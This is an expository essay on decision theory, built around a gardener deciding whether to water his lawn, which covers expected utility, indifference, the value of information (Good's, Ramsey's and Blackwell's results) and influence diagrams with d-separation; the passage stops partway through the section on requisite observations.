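# Why Agents Care About Things They Do Not Value: Information, Influence and Instrumental Relevance in Decision Theory

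## What an agent values, what it is indifferent to, and what it still needs to know

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the standard account, on which an agent's choices depend on its beliefs and its desires or values. Yet much of what an agent studies or tries to influence before acting is not something it values. A traveller may read a railway timetable closely, but she would not mind if every timetable vanished as long as she caught her train. The timetable matters to her only because she wants to catch the train, and decision theorists have worked out in some detail how the importance of one thing can depend on another in this way.

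Everitt, Fox and colleagues use causal diagrams to study what agents, including AI systems, have reason to learn and to control. In one of their examples, a gardener, Mr Jones, is deciding whether to water his lawn. He has a weather forecast and can see whether the newspaper came that morning. Suppose he values green grass at 10, brown grass at 0 and the bother of watering at −4, and cares about nothing else. The grass will be green if it rains or if he waters it, and brown otherwise. Before he looks at the forecast, he thinks there is a 50% chance of rain.

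| | Rain (probability 0.5) | No rain (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Green grass, bother: 6 | Green grass, bother: 6 | 6 |
| Don't water | Green grass, no bother: 10 | Brown grass, no bother: 0 | 5 |

The rows are *acts*, the things he can choose to do. The columns are *states*, features of the world that he does not control and is unsure about. Each cell holds an *outcome*, a full description of how things turn out in every respect he cares about. A *probability* measures how confident he is that a state obtains, and a *utility* is a number for how much he values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, with each one weighted by its probability:

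EU(act) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome of that act in that state)

Watering has an expected utility of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6. Leaving the lawn alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. According to expected utility theory, an agent should choose an act with the highest expected utility, so the gardener should water.

### What the numbers mean

A utility of 6 is partly arbitrary, because the zero and the size of the unit are free choices, as they are on a thermometer. But an outcome's relative position between the best and the worst is not arbitrary. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using lotteries to find it. In the gardener's case, we would ask him to compare green grass with the effort of watering to a gamble between green grass without effort (10) and brown grass (0), and ask what chance of winning would make the two equally good to him.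 If he answers 60 per cent, green grass with the effort of watering is six-tenths of the way up his scale, so its utility is 6.

Not watering the lawn is a gamble of this kind, which he wins if it rains. So he should water if he thinks the chance of rain is below 60 per cent, and not water if he thinks it is above that.

A ranking of the outcomes alone would not have settled this. If the bother of watering rose from 4 to 6, he would still rank the outcomes in the same order, but watering would yield only 4, and he should rely on the chance of rain instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a similar pair of cases about an umbrella. In both, staying dry and unencumbered ranks first, staying dry with an umbrella second and getting wet last. Taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility in one case, by 5 to 4, but leaving it at home does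 in the other, by 4.4 to 4, because the utilities differ.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also requires the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts. Suppose the gardener had labelled his columns "the grass ends up green" and "the grass ends up brown". He could then reason that watering is wasted effort in either case, so he should never water anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who talks himself out of studying for an exam in the same way. Both forget that the act changes how likely each state is. Rain can be a state because watering doesn't affect whether it rains. The colour of the grass does depend on watering, so it belongs in the cells, as part of the outcome.

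The table also leaves out a lot, including the water bill and whether there are guests on Sunday. Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) made the division into acts, states and outcomes standard, called a problem that specifies everything relevant to the agent a "grand world". Nobody solves problems that complete. Johanna Thoma's *Decision Theory* reports James Joyce's test for when a smaller problem is enough, which is that the agent must be justified in believing that the full problem would have the same answer.

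### Three things called indifference

"Indifferent" has at least three uses in this literature. In one of them, "the gardener is indifferent to rain" is true, though it sounds false because so much depends on rain.

In the formal theory of preference, an agent is indifferent between two options when it finds each at least as good as the other. The gardener is indifferent between watering and not watering when his probability of rain is exactly 0.6, because both are then worth 6. His indifference between these options depends on his present beliefs, and almost any news about the weather would end it, so he has good reason to look at the sky.

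People also say "I'm indifferent" when they have no preference at all, which is different from valuing two options equally. Thoma's example is someone who has lived in Germany all her life and has never asked herself whether she would rather live in Nebraska or Wyoming. A harder case is Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who must choose between looking after his sick mother and joining the French Resistance. He may think about it for weeks and still be unable to compare the two on one scale. A rough way to tell his condition from a tie is to make one option slightly better and see whether that settles the choice. If someone lends the gardener a lighter hose when he is at his tie, he waters, but if Sartre's young man is offered a slightly warmer coat for joining the Resistance, he is as stuck as before. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and they disagree about how much it proves.

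Whether indifference differs from incomparability depends on what a preference is. If it is a judgement about which option is better, the two differ, because an agent can fail to make that judgement. If it is only a disposition to choose, then, as Thoma points out, the distinction disappears, because the young man will end up doing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three kinds of gap in preference: those that reflection or further knowledge would close in exactly one way, those that could close in several ways, and those that nothing will close, as in a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. More information helps with a gap that comes from ignorance, but not when an agent knows all about both options and still cannot compare them.

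The third use is the one that bears on information and influence. An agent is *indifferent in itself* towards a thing when changing that thing while everything the agent values stays the same does not change the agent's utility. The top row of the table shows that the gardener is indifferent to rain in this sense. If he has watered, the grass is green and he has had the bother of watering, so his utility is 6 whether or not it rains. In the bottom row, where he has not watered, his utility is 10 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, because the rain changes the grass, which he does value. If a neighbour's sprinkler had kept the lawn green on a dry day, his utility would have been 10 without rain.

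The rule for describing outcomes gives a way to check for this attitude. Joyce holds that a description of an outcome is incomplete whenever the agent would strictly prefer that outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it. Adding "and it rained" to "green grass, no bother" makes the gardener no happier, so the description can leave rain out. If he enjoyed the sound of rain on the shed roof, the description would have to include whether it rained, and his decision table would need more outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a contrasting case of someone deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so this person values a combination of drink and weather, and "I drink lemonade this weekend" is not a complete outcome until the weather is added.

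### Why the gardener still cares about the weather

Rain still matters to his choice, even though he does not value it. If he becomes 90 per cent confident of rain, leaving the lawn alone is worth 9 and watering is worth 6, so he should not water. If he is only 10 per cent confident, leaving it alone is worth 1 and watering is still worth 6, so he should water. His utilities are the same in both cases: green grass is worth 10, and the bother of watering subtracts 4. The change in his belief about rain is enough to reverse what he should do.

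We can make the same point using Richard Jeffrey's theory, the main alternative to Savage's, which measures the desirability of any proposition by averaging over the ways it could come true. Suppose the gardener thinks he is as likely to water as not, whether or not it rains. Rain then has a desirability of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8, and a dry day has 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3. Rain is 5 points more desirable, so he would be pleased to hear it was coming, although he does not value rain in itself. If he were certain to water, both figures would be 6 and he would be indifferent to the news.

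Philosophers distinguish intrinsic preferences, which do not depend on other preferences, from extrinsic ones, which an agent derives from other preferences with the help of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of a person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stopped believing this, she might well lose the preference, but she would still want healthy teeth. The gardener's interest in the weather is extrinsic in the same way. A thing has *instrumental relevance* to a choice when it bears on the choice only because it affects, or is evidence about, something the agent values.

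The gardener values green grass and is indifferent in themselves to rain, the weather forecast and the newspaper's arrival, but rain and the forecast still matter to what he should do. Rain matters because it makes the grass green. The forecast matters because it is evidence about rain, and therefore about the grass, although altering the printed forecast would not help the lawn. As Everitt and colleagues describe the case, the newspaper's arrival neither affects the grass nor provides evidence about it, so he can ignore it. If the delivery boy stayed at home whenever the clouds looked bad, a missing newspaper would also be evidence about rain.

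Everitt and colleagues observe that information can travel both ways along a causal link, but influence travels only forwards. Wet ground is evidence of rain and rain is evidence of wet ground, but wetting the ground does not make it rain. One event can also be evidence of another when neither causes the other. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, although the first toss does not affect the second.

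### Learning from evidence

The coin is a convenient way to show how beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence. Say that it is either fair or double-headed, with probability 0.5 each. Before any toss, the probability of heads on the second toss is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. The probability of heads on both tosses is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625. *Conditionalization* is the rule that, on learning E, an agent should move its belief in any claim H to the probability that H already had conditional on E:

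P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) = P_old(H and E) / P_old(E)

After one head, then, the probability of a second is 0.625 / 0.75, or about 0.83.

To apply the rule to a forecast, the gardener takes the probability he had already assigned to rain given a forecast like this one and makes it his new probability of rain. He then checks which side of 0.6 it falls on. The rule also explains why he can ignore the newspaper, since his probability of rain given that the paper has come is the 0.5 he started with. The forecast's value to him depends on how often it would move his probability across 0.6.

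Conditionalization in this form applies only when the agent becomes certain of something. A person planning a holiday in Florida may come to think a hurricane more likely without becoming certain of it, and Jeffrey also proposed a more general rule for such cases. Thoma mentions one defence of conditionalizing, on which accurate belief is a kind of utility and agents who conditionalize do best at getting it.

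### Judging acts by their effects or by their news

So far the probability of rain has been the same whatever the gardener does. But the probability of a state often depends on the act, and then calculating expected utility requires the probability of each state *given* the act. Decision theorists disagree about what "given" should mean.

*Evidential decision theory*, which Jeffrey endorsed, takes the probability of a state given an act to be the ordinary conditional probability, P(state and act) / P(act). On this view, an act is as good as the news that one is going to perform it. *Causal decision theory* is the view that an agent should judge an act by what it would bring about, so if the act has no influence on a state, the agent should leave that state's probability unchanged when evaluating the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory describes this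 as putting efficacy ahead of auspiciousness.

The gardener's watering neither affects the rain nor indicates it, so the evidential and causal theories both give 6 for watering and 5 for leaving the lawn alone. Now suppose that falling air pressure brings rain and also gives him headaches that tend to keep him indoors. The probability of rain is 0.7 given that he does not water and 0.3 given that he does, and he is equally likely to do either, so the overall probability of rain is still 0.5. On the evidential theory, leaving the lawn alone is now worth 7, which is better than watering. On the causal theory it is still worth 5, because staying indoors does not cause rain, so he should water.

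The causal verdict seems sensible here. Evidential theorists can reply that he knows whether he has a headache, and that once he accounts for this, his decision is no further evidence about the weather. That reply seems right for headaches, but it is less clear that it works for Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already filled a box or left it empty according to what it expects the agent to choose. Some philosophers think the evidential theory gives the correct answer there, because people who follow it tend to end up richer. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi object that the evidential formula requires a person to assign probabilities to her own acts, which she should not do while she is still freely deciding among them. Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks that neither theory gets every case right. In his view, Newcomb cases support the causal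 theory, while some of Arif Ahmed's examples support the evidential one.

### The main views and where they part

On the standard view, information matters because it might change an agent's choices. A theorem of the statistician I. J. Good supports this view: under certain assumptions, having information never lowers expected utility if the agent gives up nothing to get it and neither likes nor dislikes having it. Researchers who work with causal diagrams also hold that one can often tell from the diagram alone what an agent could usefully learn or would gain by controlling, as the gardener would gain from controlling the rain. The disputes are mostly about the assumptions. Jeffrey's theory treats acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions that an agent can both believe and desire, which makes it harder to separate what the gardener values from what he merely uses. When a predictor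 or a rival responds to what an agent knows, knowing more can leave the agent worse off, and causal and evidential theorists disagree about whose theory can preserve Good's result. Some philosophers think that an agent who is especially averse to risk, or whose beliefs are too vague for a single probability, may reasonably refuse information even when getting it requires no sacrifice; others take such refusals as a sign that something is wrong with the attitudes behind them. An agent may also doubt that its later self will use the information well. Some people want or dread knowing a thing regardless of what they could do about it, so for them knowledge is itself an outcome they care about, not just a means to other outcomes.

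## The view that information matters only through the choices it changes

The gardener can read the forecast before deciding whether to water the lawn, or decide without it. On the classical view, the forecast is worth the difference in expected utility between these two plans. That difference can come only from days on which the forecast changes what he does. If he is going to water regardless, the lawn and the effort are the same whether he reads it or not.

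To calculate the difference, take each result the observation might have, such as a forecast of rain or a forecast of dry weather. Find the expected utility of the best act given that result, average these figures according to how likely the results are, and subtract the expected utility of the best act without the observation:

Value of information = Σ P(result) × max EU(act | result) − max EU(act)

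Here "max" means the highest figure that any available act achieves.

### What a forecast is worth to the gardener

Without further information, the gardener waters and expects 6. Suppose he could find out for certain whether it will rain. Half the time he would learn that it will, leave the lawn alone and get 10. The other half he would learn that it won't, water and get 6. The average is 8, so perfect information about rain is worth 8 − 6 = 2.

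Real forecasts are sometimes wrong. Suppose the forecast is right on 80 per cent of wet days and 80 per cent of dry days. Since he thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, he expects half the forecasts to be for rain. After a forecast of rain, his probability of rain is 0.8, so he leaves the lawn alone, which is worth 8. After a forecast of dry weather, his probability of rain is 0.2. Leaving the lawn alone is then worth only 2, so he waters it and gets 6. The average of 8 and 6 is 7, compared with 6 without a forecast, so the forecast is worth 1.

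A forecast that is right 55 per cent of the time is worth nothing to him, because he waters the lawn whatever it predicts. Even when it predicts rain, leaving the lawn alone has an expected value of only 5.5, which is less than the value of watering.

| What he learns before choosing | His best plan | Expected utility | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Water | 6 | 0 |
| Whether it will rain | Water only if it will be dry | 8 | 2 |
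| A forecast that is right 80% of the time | Water only if the forecast is dry | 7 | 1 |
| A forecast that is right 55% of the time | Water | 6 | 0 |

The 55 per cent forecast is still evidence about rain, so it should make him a little more confident one way or the other, and he could make money from it by betting on the weather at even odds. But it never raises his probability of rain above 0.6, the point at which he would change his decision about the lawn. A forecast that was wrong 80 per cent of the time, however, would be worth as much to him as one that was right 80 per cent of the time, because he could do the opposite of what it suggested.

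The value also depends on what he believed beforehand. Suppose a neighbour has the same utilities but thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance of rain. A rain forecast from the 80 per cent source would raise her probability to about 0.31, which is not enough to stop her watering, so that source is worthless to her. Perfect information is worth 0.4 to her, because one day in ten it would save her the bother of watering, which has a disutility of 4. Perfect information is worth the most, 2.4, to someone whose probability of rain is exactly 0.6 and who is therefore indifferent between watering and not watering.

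### Why more evidence should be better

The theorem behind these calculations is named after I. J. Good, though several people had proved versions of it before him. Good was answering a puzzle that A. J. Ayer raised in 1957 for philosophers who think of probability as a logical relation between a claim and some evidence. Suppose you are considering a bet on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning relative to the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, and another relative to everything you know about the race. On the logical view, both probabilities are correct for the evidence they use. Ayer asked why you should bet according to the one based on more evidence.

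Good answered in a three-page note in 1967 that an agent who maximizes expected utility expects to do at least as well by using the extra evidence as by ignoring it. He added that if you already have the evidence and are deciding whether to use it, you can treat consulting your records as another observation. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces earlier versions of the result. Leonard Savage proved it in 1954, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer treated the value of sampling in 1961, and Dennis Lindley stated part of the proof in 1965. Good acknowledged the influence of the last two works. He thought his own contribution was to connect the mathematics with Ayer's puzzle, which he said seventeen distinguished philosophers of science had failed to do.

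Torsell adds the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson to this history. She published a closely related argument in 1931. One of her examples is a playing card lying face down. If you know only that it came from an ordinary pack, the probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. If you then notice a mark on its back, and know that a fifth of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings, the probability falls to 1/5. Hosiasson considered someone who makes a long series of bets, and showed that their total expected gain is at least as large when they know more about each case. Her argument covers a special kind of decision problem and relies on some assumptions about how often things happen, whereas Good's covers any choice among a set of acts and treats every probability as a degree of belief.

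Frank Ramsey wrote a proof in the 1920s on two manuscript pages, which were published sixty years after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). He used φ(p) for the highest expected payoff available to an agent that believes some proposition with probability p. The gardener waters when his probability of rain is below 0.6, so φ(p) is 6. Above 0.6 he doesn't water, and φ(p) is 10p. The graph of φ(p) is therefore flat up to 0.6 and then rises.

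The 80 per cent forecast will move the gardener's probability from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances. The graph of φ has a height of 8 at 0.8 and 6 at 0.2, so a straight line between those two points has a height of 7 at 0.5. The graph has a height of only 6 there. The gap of 1 is the value of the forecast, and Ramsey's diagram marks the same gap. It can never be negative because φ is *convex*, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

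Ramsey concluded that the gap is always positive unless the new fact is irrelevant to the proposition, which seems to conflict with the worthless 55 per cent forecast. The results differ because Ramsey's agent can adjust its action by any amount, and its best action lies somewhere between the extremes and shifts with its beliefs. Any relevant evidence therefore lets it choose a slightly better action. The gardener can only water or not water, so small changes in his beliefs make no difference to what he does.

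### Proving Good's theorem

Savage's approach makes the result easy to see. Once the gardener can read the forecast, he has four plans to choose from. He can water whatever the forecast (worth 6), leave the lawn alone whatever the forecast (worth 5), water only when the forecast is dry (worth 7), or water only when the forecast is for rain (worth 4). The two plans that ignore the forecast are still available, so the best of the four cannot be worse than the better of those two.

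The general proof has five steps and uses a set of acts A, a set of states S and a set of possible results E, exactly one of which will occur.

1. An agent that chooses now picks the act with the highest expected utility, so choosing now is worth max over A of Σ P(S) × U(A, S), where the sum runs over the states.

2. The probability of a state is the average of its probabilities given each result: P(S) = Σ P(E) × P(S | E). Choosing now is therefore worth max over A of Σ P(E) × EU(A | E), where the sum now runs over the results.

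3. An agent that looks first will pick the best act for whichever result it finds, so looking first is worth Σ P(E) × [max over A of EU(A | E)].

4. Let A* be the act that is best now. After any particular result, the best act is at least as good as A*, because A* is still available: max over A of EU(A | E) ≥ EU(A* | E).

5. Multiply both sides by P(E) and add up over the results. The left-hand side becomes the value of looking first. The right-hand side becomes the expected utility of A*, which is the value of choosing now. So looking first is worth at least as much.

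As Skyrms observes in *The Value of Knowledge*, the expressions in steps 2 and 3 differ only in the order of two operations. An agent that chooses now averages over the results and then takes the maximum. An agent that looks first takes the maximum for each result and then averages. With the 80 per cent forecast, the gardener's figures are:

| | Forecast of rain (probability 0.5) | Forecast of dry weather (probability 0.5) | Average |
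|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Don't water | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Whichever is better | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The maximum of the averages is 6, and the average of the maxima is 7. This inequality is easy to reverse by mistake. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz does so in his 2021 blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, so that choosing now comes out at least as good as looking first. The slip does not affect his objections to the theorem.

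Looking first is strictly better when no single act is best, or tied for best, after every result that might occur. Torsell says instead that the gain is positive unless the set of best acts is the same for each result, which is too broad. If a forecast is right exactly 60 per cent of the time, watering and not watering are both worth 6 after a forecast of rain, and only watering is best after a dry forecast. The sets of best acts differ, but the gardener can water in either case without losing anything, so the forecast is worth nothing.

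The theorem concerns what an agent can expect before looking, and does not guarantee that looking will turn out well. On one day in ten, the 80 per cent forecast will predict rain and the day will be dry. The gardener will leave the lawn unwatered and get 0, when he would have got 6 without looking. He should still read the forecast, because on four days in ten it will correctly predict rain and save him the work of watering.

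### What the proof assumes

Most of the assumptions are easy to miss, because the notation takes them for granted. Skyrms and Schwarz between them identify nearly all of these:

- The agent ranks acts by expected utility, using a single probability for each state and a single utility for each outcome.
- The probabilities of the states do not depend on which act the agent chooses. Skyrms points out that the theorem fails in Jeffrey's evidential theory, where an act can be evidence about the state.
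- Looking does not change the state or make any state more or less likely, and it leaves the agent with the same acts to choose from. Skyrms mentions a film in which Lou Costello makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it.
- The information is free, so the utility of an act in a state is the same whether or not the agent has learned anything.
- Exactly one of the possible results is true, and the agent learns which one it is and nothing else. Schwarz argues that this hardly ever holds exactly, because someone who learns a fact also learns that they now know it.
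- The agent will update by conditionalization, and is certain of this beforehand.
- The agent will then choose an act with the highest expected utility, and is certain of this too. It would be false of a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusions from the evidence and then picks the worst act available.
- The agent will value outcomes after looking just as it did before.

The agent must also be able to postpone its choice. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get another piece of free information and can put off acting for any finite time. If it accepted every piece, it would never act. Good's theorem compares choosing now with choosing after getting the information, so it does not support a policy of never choosing.

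### Evidence that falls short of certainty

The proof also assumes that the agent becomes certain of one of the results, which often doesn't happen. Suppose the gardener glances at the sky at dusk to see whether the clouds are dark. He thinks rain is 80 per cent likely if they are and 20 per cent likely if they aren't, and he thinks the clouds are as likely to be dark as not. The light is poor, so he expects to end up either 90 per cent or 10 per cent confident that they are dark, and he thinks each outcome is equally likely.

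Richard Jeffrey's rule for such cases, *probability kinematics*, applies when an experience changes the agent's confidence that the clouds are dark, but not the probability of rain given dark clouds or given lighter ones. If the gardener becomes 90 per cent confident of dark clouds, his new probability of rain is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and he should leave the lawn alone, which is worth 7.4. If he becomes 10 per cent confident, it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, and he should water, which is worth 6. Looking first is worth 6.7 on average, so the glance is worth 0.7. A clear view of the clouds would be worth 1, the same as the 80 per cent forecast.

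Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, generalized Good's argument to agents who update in this way, and showed that the original theorem is a special case. Skyrms explains why the argument still works. The gardener may have no words for exactly what he will see at dusk, but he can describe the beliefs he might end up with. He can therefore treat "I will end up 90 per cent confident that the clouds are dark" as if it were the result of an experiment, and apply Good's proof to it.

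This works only if he trusts the change in his beliefs. His current probability for rain, given that he will end up with a probability of 0.74, must also be 0.74. Skyrms calls this requirement condition M. It implies that his present probability equals the average of the probabilities he might end up with. Here, his present probability of 0.5 is the average of 0.74 and 0.26.

Skyrms then argues that condition M is enough without Jeffrey's rule. Because Ramsey's function φ is convex, the average of its values at the agent's possible later probabilities is at least its value at the average of those probabilities. By condition M, that average is the agent's present probability, so the agent can expect to do at least as well by waiting for its beliefs to change as by acting now. This holds whatever causes the change, even if it is a sudden insight without any new observation. But the agent must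 be confident that the process is a way of learning, and Ulysses did not have that confidence about listening to the Sirens.

### From utility to a price

The gardener's gain of 1 is measured in utility, not money, and equals a quarter of the bother of watering. Ronald Howard, who helped found the applied field of decision analysis, showed in 1966 how to value information in money. Howard and Matheson reprinted his paper in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Howard was dissatisfied with Claude Shannon's information theory as a guide to decisions because it measures information by probabilities alone. If losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either contains the same amount of information by Shannon's measure.

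Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. The lowest bidder wins, and if the company wins, its profit is its bid minus its cost. It does not know its cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, or the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. With no more information, its best bid is 1.25. Howard then imagined a clairvoyant offering to reveal one or both of these numbers.

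| What the company learns before bidding | Expected profit | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27/96 | 0 |
| Its own cost | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The lowest rival bid | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | 56/96 | 29/96 |

The rival bid varies over a range only twice as wide as the company's cost, but learning the bid is worth 27 times as much as learning the cost. A company that knows the rival bid can decide whether to win the contract by bidding just below it, whereas knowing its own cost only helps it choose a more suitable bid. The company should spend no more than 1/96 on an accountant's study of its costs, because it could not learn more from the study than from the clairvoyant.

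Learning both numbers is worth 29/96, although their separate values add up to only 28/96, so it can be a mistake to value pieces of information one at a time. In an extreme case, the gardener receives a forecast as a red or green card without knowing which colour means rain. Neither the card nor the key to the colours is worth anything to him alone, but together they are worth as much as the forecast. The opposite happens with two copies of the same newspaper, where either copy is worth something alone but the second adds nothing.

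Howard measured everything by expected profit, which, as he noted in a sequel, suits a company that is indifferent to risk. In his example, a company that bids 1.25 can never lose money, because its cost is at most 1. Once it learns the lowest rival bid, its best policy is to undercut any bid above 0.5, the average cost. If the rival bid is 0.6 and the cost turns out to be 0.9, the company loses about 0.3. The information doubles the company's expected profit but also exposes it to losses, so a company that could not survive a loss might value the information quite differently.

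Even translating the value of information into money needs care when the agent is averse to risk. Suppose a man must choose between a certain £36 and a bet that pays £100 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. He has no other money, thinks rain is 50 per cent likely, and has a utility equal to the square root of the pounds he ends up with. His possible utilities are 6, 10 and 0, as in the gardener's first decision table, so perfect information about rain raises his expected utility from 6 to 8. Those are the utilities of a sure £36 and a sure £64, which suggests that the information is worth £28 to him.

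In fact he should pay no more than about £24.89. If he pays that much out of his winnings, he will have £75.11 if it rains and £11.11 if it doesn't. The square roots are about 8.67 and 3.33, and their average is 6, which is what he could have expected without the information. He pays the same fee either way, but losing that money hurts him more when he has won only £36.

In *Efficient Value of Information Computation*, Shachter (2013) converts expected utilities into dollars and subtracts, as in the £28 calculation, and acknowledges that the difference only approximates the value of information. It is exact if the agent's utility rises linearly with money. It is also exact if the agent's attitude to a given gamble does not depend on their wealth, because a fixed fee then lowers the cash equivalent of every gamble by exactly the fee. But the unconverted difference in expected utility is a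 price only in the linear case, with utility measured in units of money.

### When one source is better for everyone

So far the value of each source has depended on who is using it. But sometimes one source is at least as good as another for every possible user. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out exactly when this happens.

Suppose a printer swaps "rain" and "dry" in the newspaper's forecast on one day in six, at random. A forecast that was right 80 per cent of the time when it left the weather office is now right only 70 per cent of the time, and its value to the gardener falls from 1 to 0.5. The printed forecast is a *garbling* of the original because anyone who had the original could produce an equivalent of the printed one by rolling a die to decide when to swap the words, without knowing anything more about the weather.

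According to Blackwell's theorem, one source is at least as valuable as another to every expected-utility maximizer, whatever their prior beliefs, values and available actions, if and only if the other source is a garbling of it. The "if" direction is easy to see, because someone with the original forecast could roll the die themselves and follow any plan that a reader of the newspaper could, so they can't be worse off. The "only if" direction is harder to show. It means that if a source is not a garbling of another, it is more valuable than the other for at least one decision.

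Many pairs of sources cannot be ranked in this way. Suppose one forecaster, Ada, predicts rain before every wet day but also before half of the dry ones. Another, Ben, predicts rain before only half of the wet days and never before a dry one. No scrambling of Ada's forecasts could match Ben's predictions of rain, which are always right, because she sometimes predicts rain before dry days. Likewise, no scrambling of Ben's forecasts could match Ada's predictions of dry weather, which are always right.

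The gardener should prefer Ben. He will water unless he has good reason not to, and on a quarter of days Ben can assure him that it will rain, which saves him a bother of 4. Ben's forecasts are therefore worth 1 to him. After Ada predicts rain, his probability of rain is only two-thirds, so leaving the lawn alone is only slightly better than watering, and her forecasts are worth 0.5. A second gardener differs only in that watering is a bother of 6. Without a forecast he leaves the lawn alone, so he needs a warning of dry weather.

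| | Value of Ada's forecasts | Value of Ben's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Bother of watering is 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bother of watering is 6 | 1 | 0.5 |

The two gardeners agree about the weather and each forecaster's reliability, and they rank the outcomes in the same order, but they should listen to different forecasters. Both forecasters provide about 0.31 bits of information, so Shannon's measure cannot determine which is better. The 80 per cent forecast provides slightly less, about 0.28 bits, but is worth twice as much as Ada's to the first gardener.

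Blackwell's theorem also has an awkward consequence for people who design explanations of AI systems. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider a doctor who has a patient's data and a model's prediction, and then receives an explanation of how the model arrived at it. The explanation depends only on the data and the prediction, so it is a garbling of what the doctor already has, and an ideal agent would gain nothing from it.

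In one example from Guo and colleagues, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. The score is 1 for a biopsy if the patient has the disease, 0 for a biopsy if the patient does not, and 0.5 for no biopsy. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimate that the patient's data would raise an ideal agent's average score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score it could achieve without the data. An explanation can help a real doctor achieve some of that gain, but it cannot increase the gain available.

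Real doctors do not learn everything they could from an X-ray, so an explanation may still improve their decisions by drawing attention to something they missed. The formula for the value of information leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the agent has already drawn every conclusion its evidence supports. Guo and colleagues therefore propose a separate measure, which compares the decisions people make with and without the explanation. They cite a review of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve the quality of people's choices.

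## The view that relevance can be read from a causal diagram

The gardener can dismiss the newspaper without doing any arithmetic. Whether it arrives has nothing to do with the weather, so no change to his utilities or the forecast's accuracy would make it worth checking whether the newspaper has come. Researchers have generalized this reasoning. They draw a diagram of what affects what and what the agent knows when it chooses, then use it alone to work out which facts could be worth learning.

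### The gardener's diagram

Ronald Howard and James Matheson described the standard drawing, the *influence diagram*, in 1981. Ovals stand for chance variables, squares for decisions and diamonds for utilities. An arrow into an oval or a diamond comes from something it depends on. An arrow into a square comes from something the agent knows when making that decision. The arrows may never lead round in a loop. The gardener's diagram has seven of them:

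- from the weather to the forecast, because the forecast depends on the weather;
- from the forecast and from the newspaper to watering, because he sees both before he decides;
- from the weather and from watering to the grass, because either rain or watering turns it green;
- from the grass and from watering to utility, because he values green grass and dislikes the bother.

The diagram contains no numbers, so it is the same whether the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time or 55 per cent. The strongest claims in it are expressed by missing arrows. Here, no arrow joins the newspaper to the weather or the grass, which means there is no direct causal link between the newspaper and either of them.

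### When one variable is evidence about another

An observation can help with a decision only if it is evidence about something the agent values. Evidence can travel along arrows in either direction. Whether it gets through a path in the diagram depends on how the arrows meet at each node and on what the agent already knows. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl set out the test for this, *d-separation*, in 1988.

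The path weather → forecast → watering is a *chain*. A neighbour who wants to predict whether the gardener will water can learn something by looking at the sky. Once she has read his forecast, looking at the sky no longer helps, because the weather affects his choice only through the forecast. Knowing the middle variable of a chain closes the path in this way.

The path forecast ← weather → grass is a *fork*. A forecast of rain is a reason to expect green grass, although the forecast does not affect the lawn. Knowing the middle of a fork also closes the path, so the forecast gives no further evidence about the grass to someone who already knows whether it rained and whether he watered.

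In the path weather → grass ← watering, the grass is a *collider*, and the path stays closed until someone learns about the grass. Suppose the gardener for once ignores the forecast and tosses a coin to decide whether to water. His watering is then no evidence about rain. But if the neighbour finds the grass green the next morning, her probability of rain rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If she then learns whether he watered, it falls back to 1/2 if he did and rises to 1 if he didn't. Learning about something further downstream, such as a friend's compliment on the green lawn, also opens the path.

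A path is closed if it contains a chain or fork whose middle node is known, or a collider where neither the middle node nor anything downstream of it is known. The known variables *d-separate* two others if every path between those two is closed. The two are then independent given the known variables, whatever probabilities one assigns to the diagram.

### Testing the forecast and the newspaper

The agent can ignore an observation if the decision and all the other observations, taken as known, d-separate it from every utility that the decision can affect. Otherwise it is a *requisite observation*. The decision is taken as known because the agent compares its acts by supposing that it performs each one in turn.

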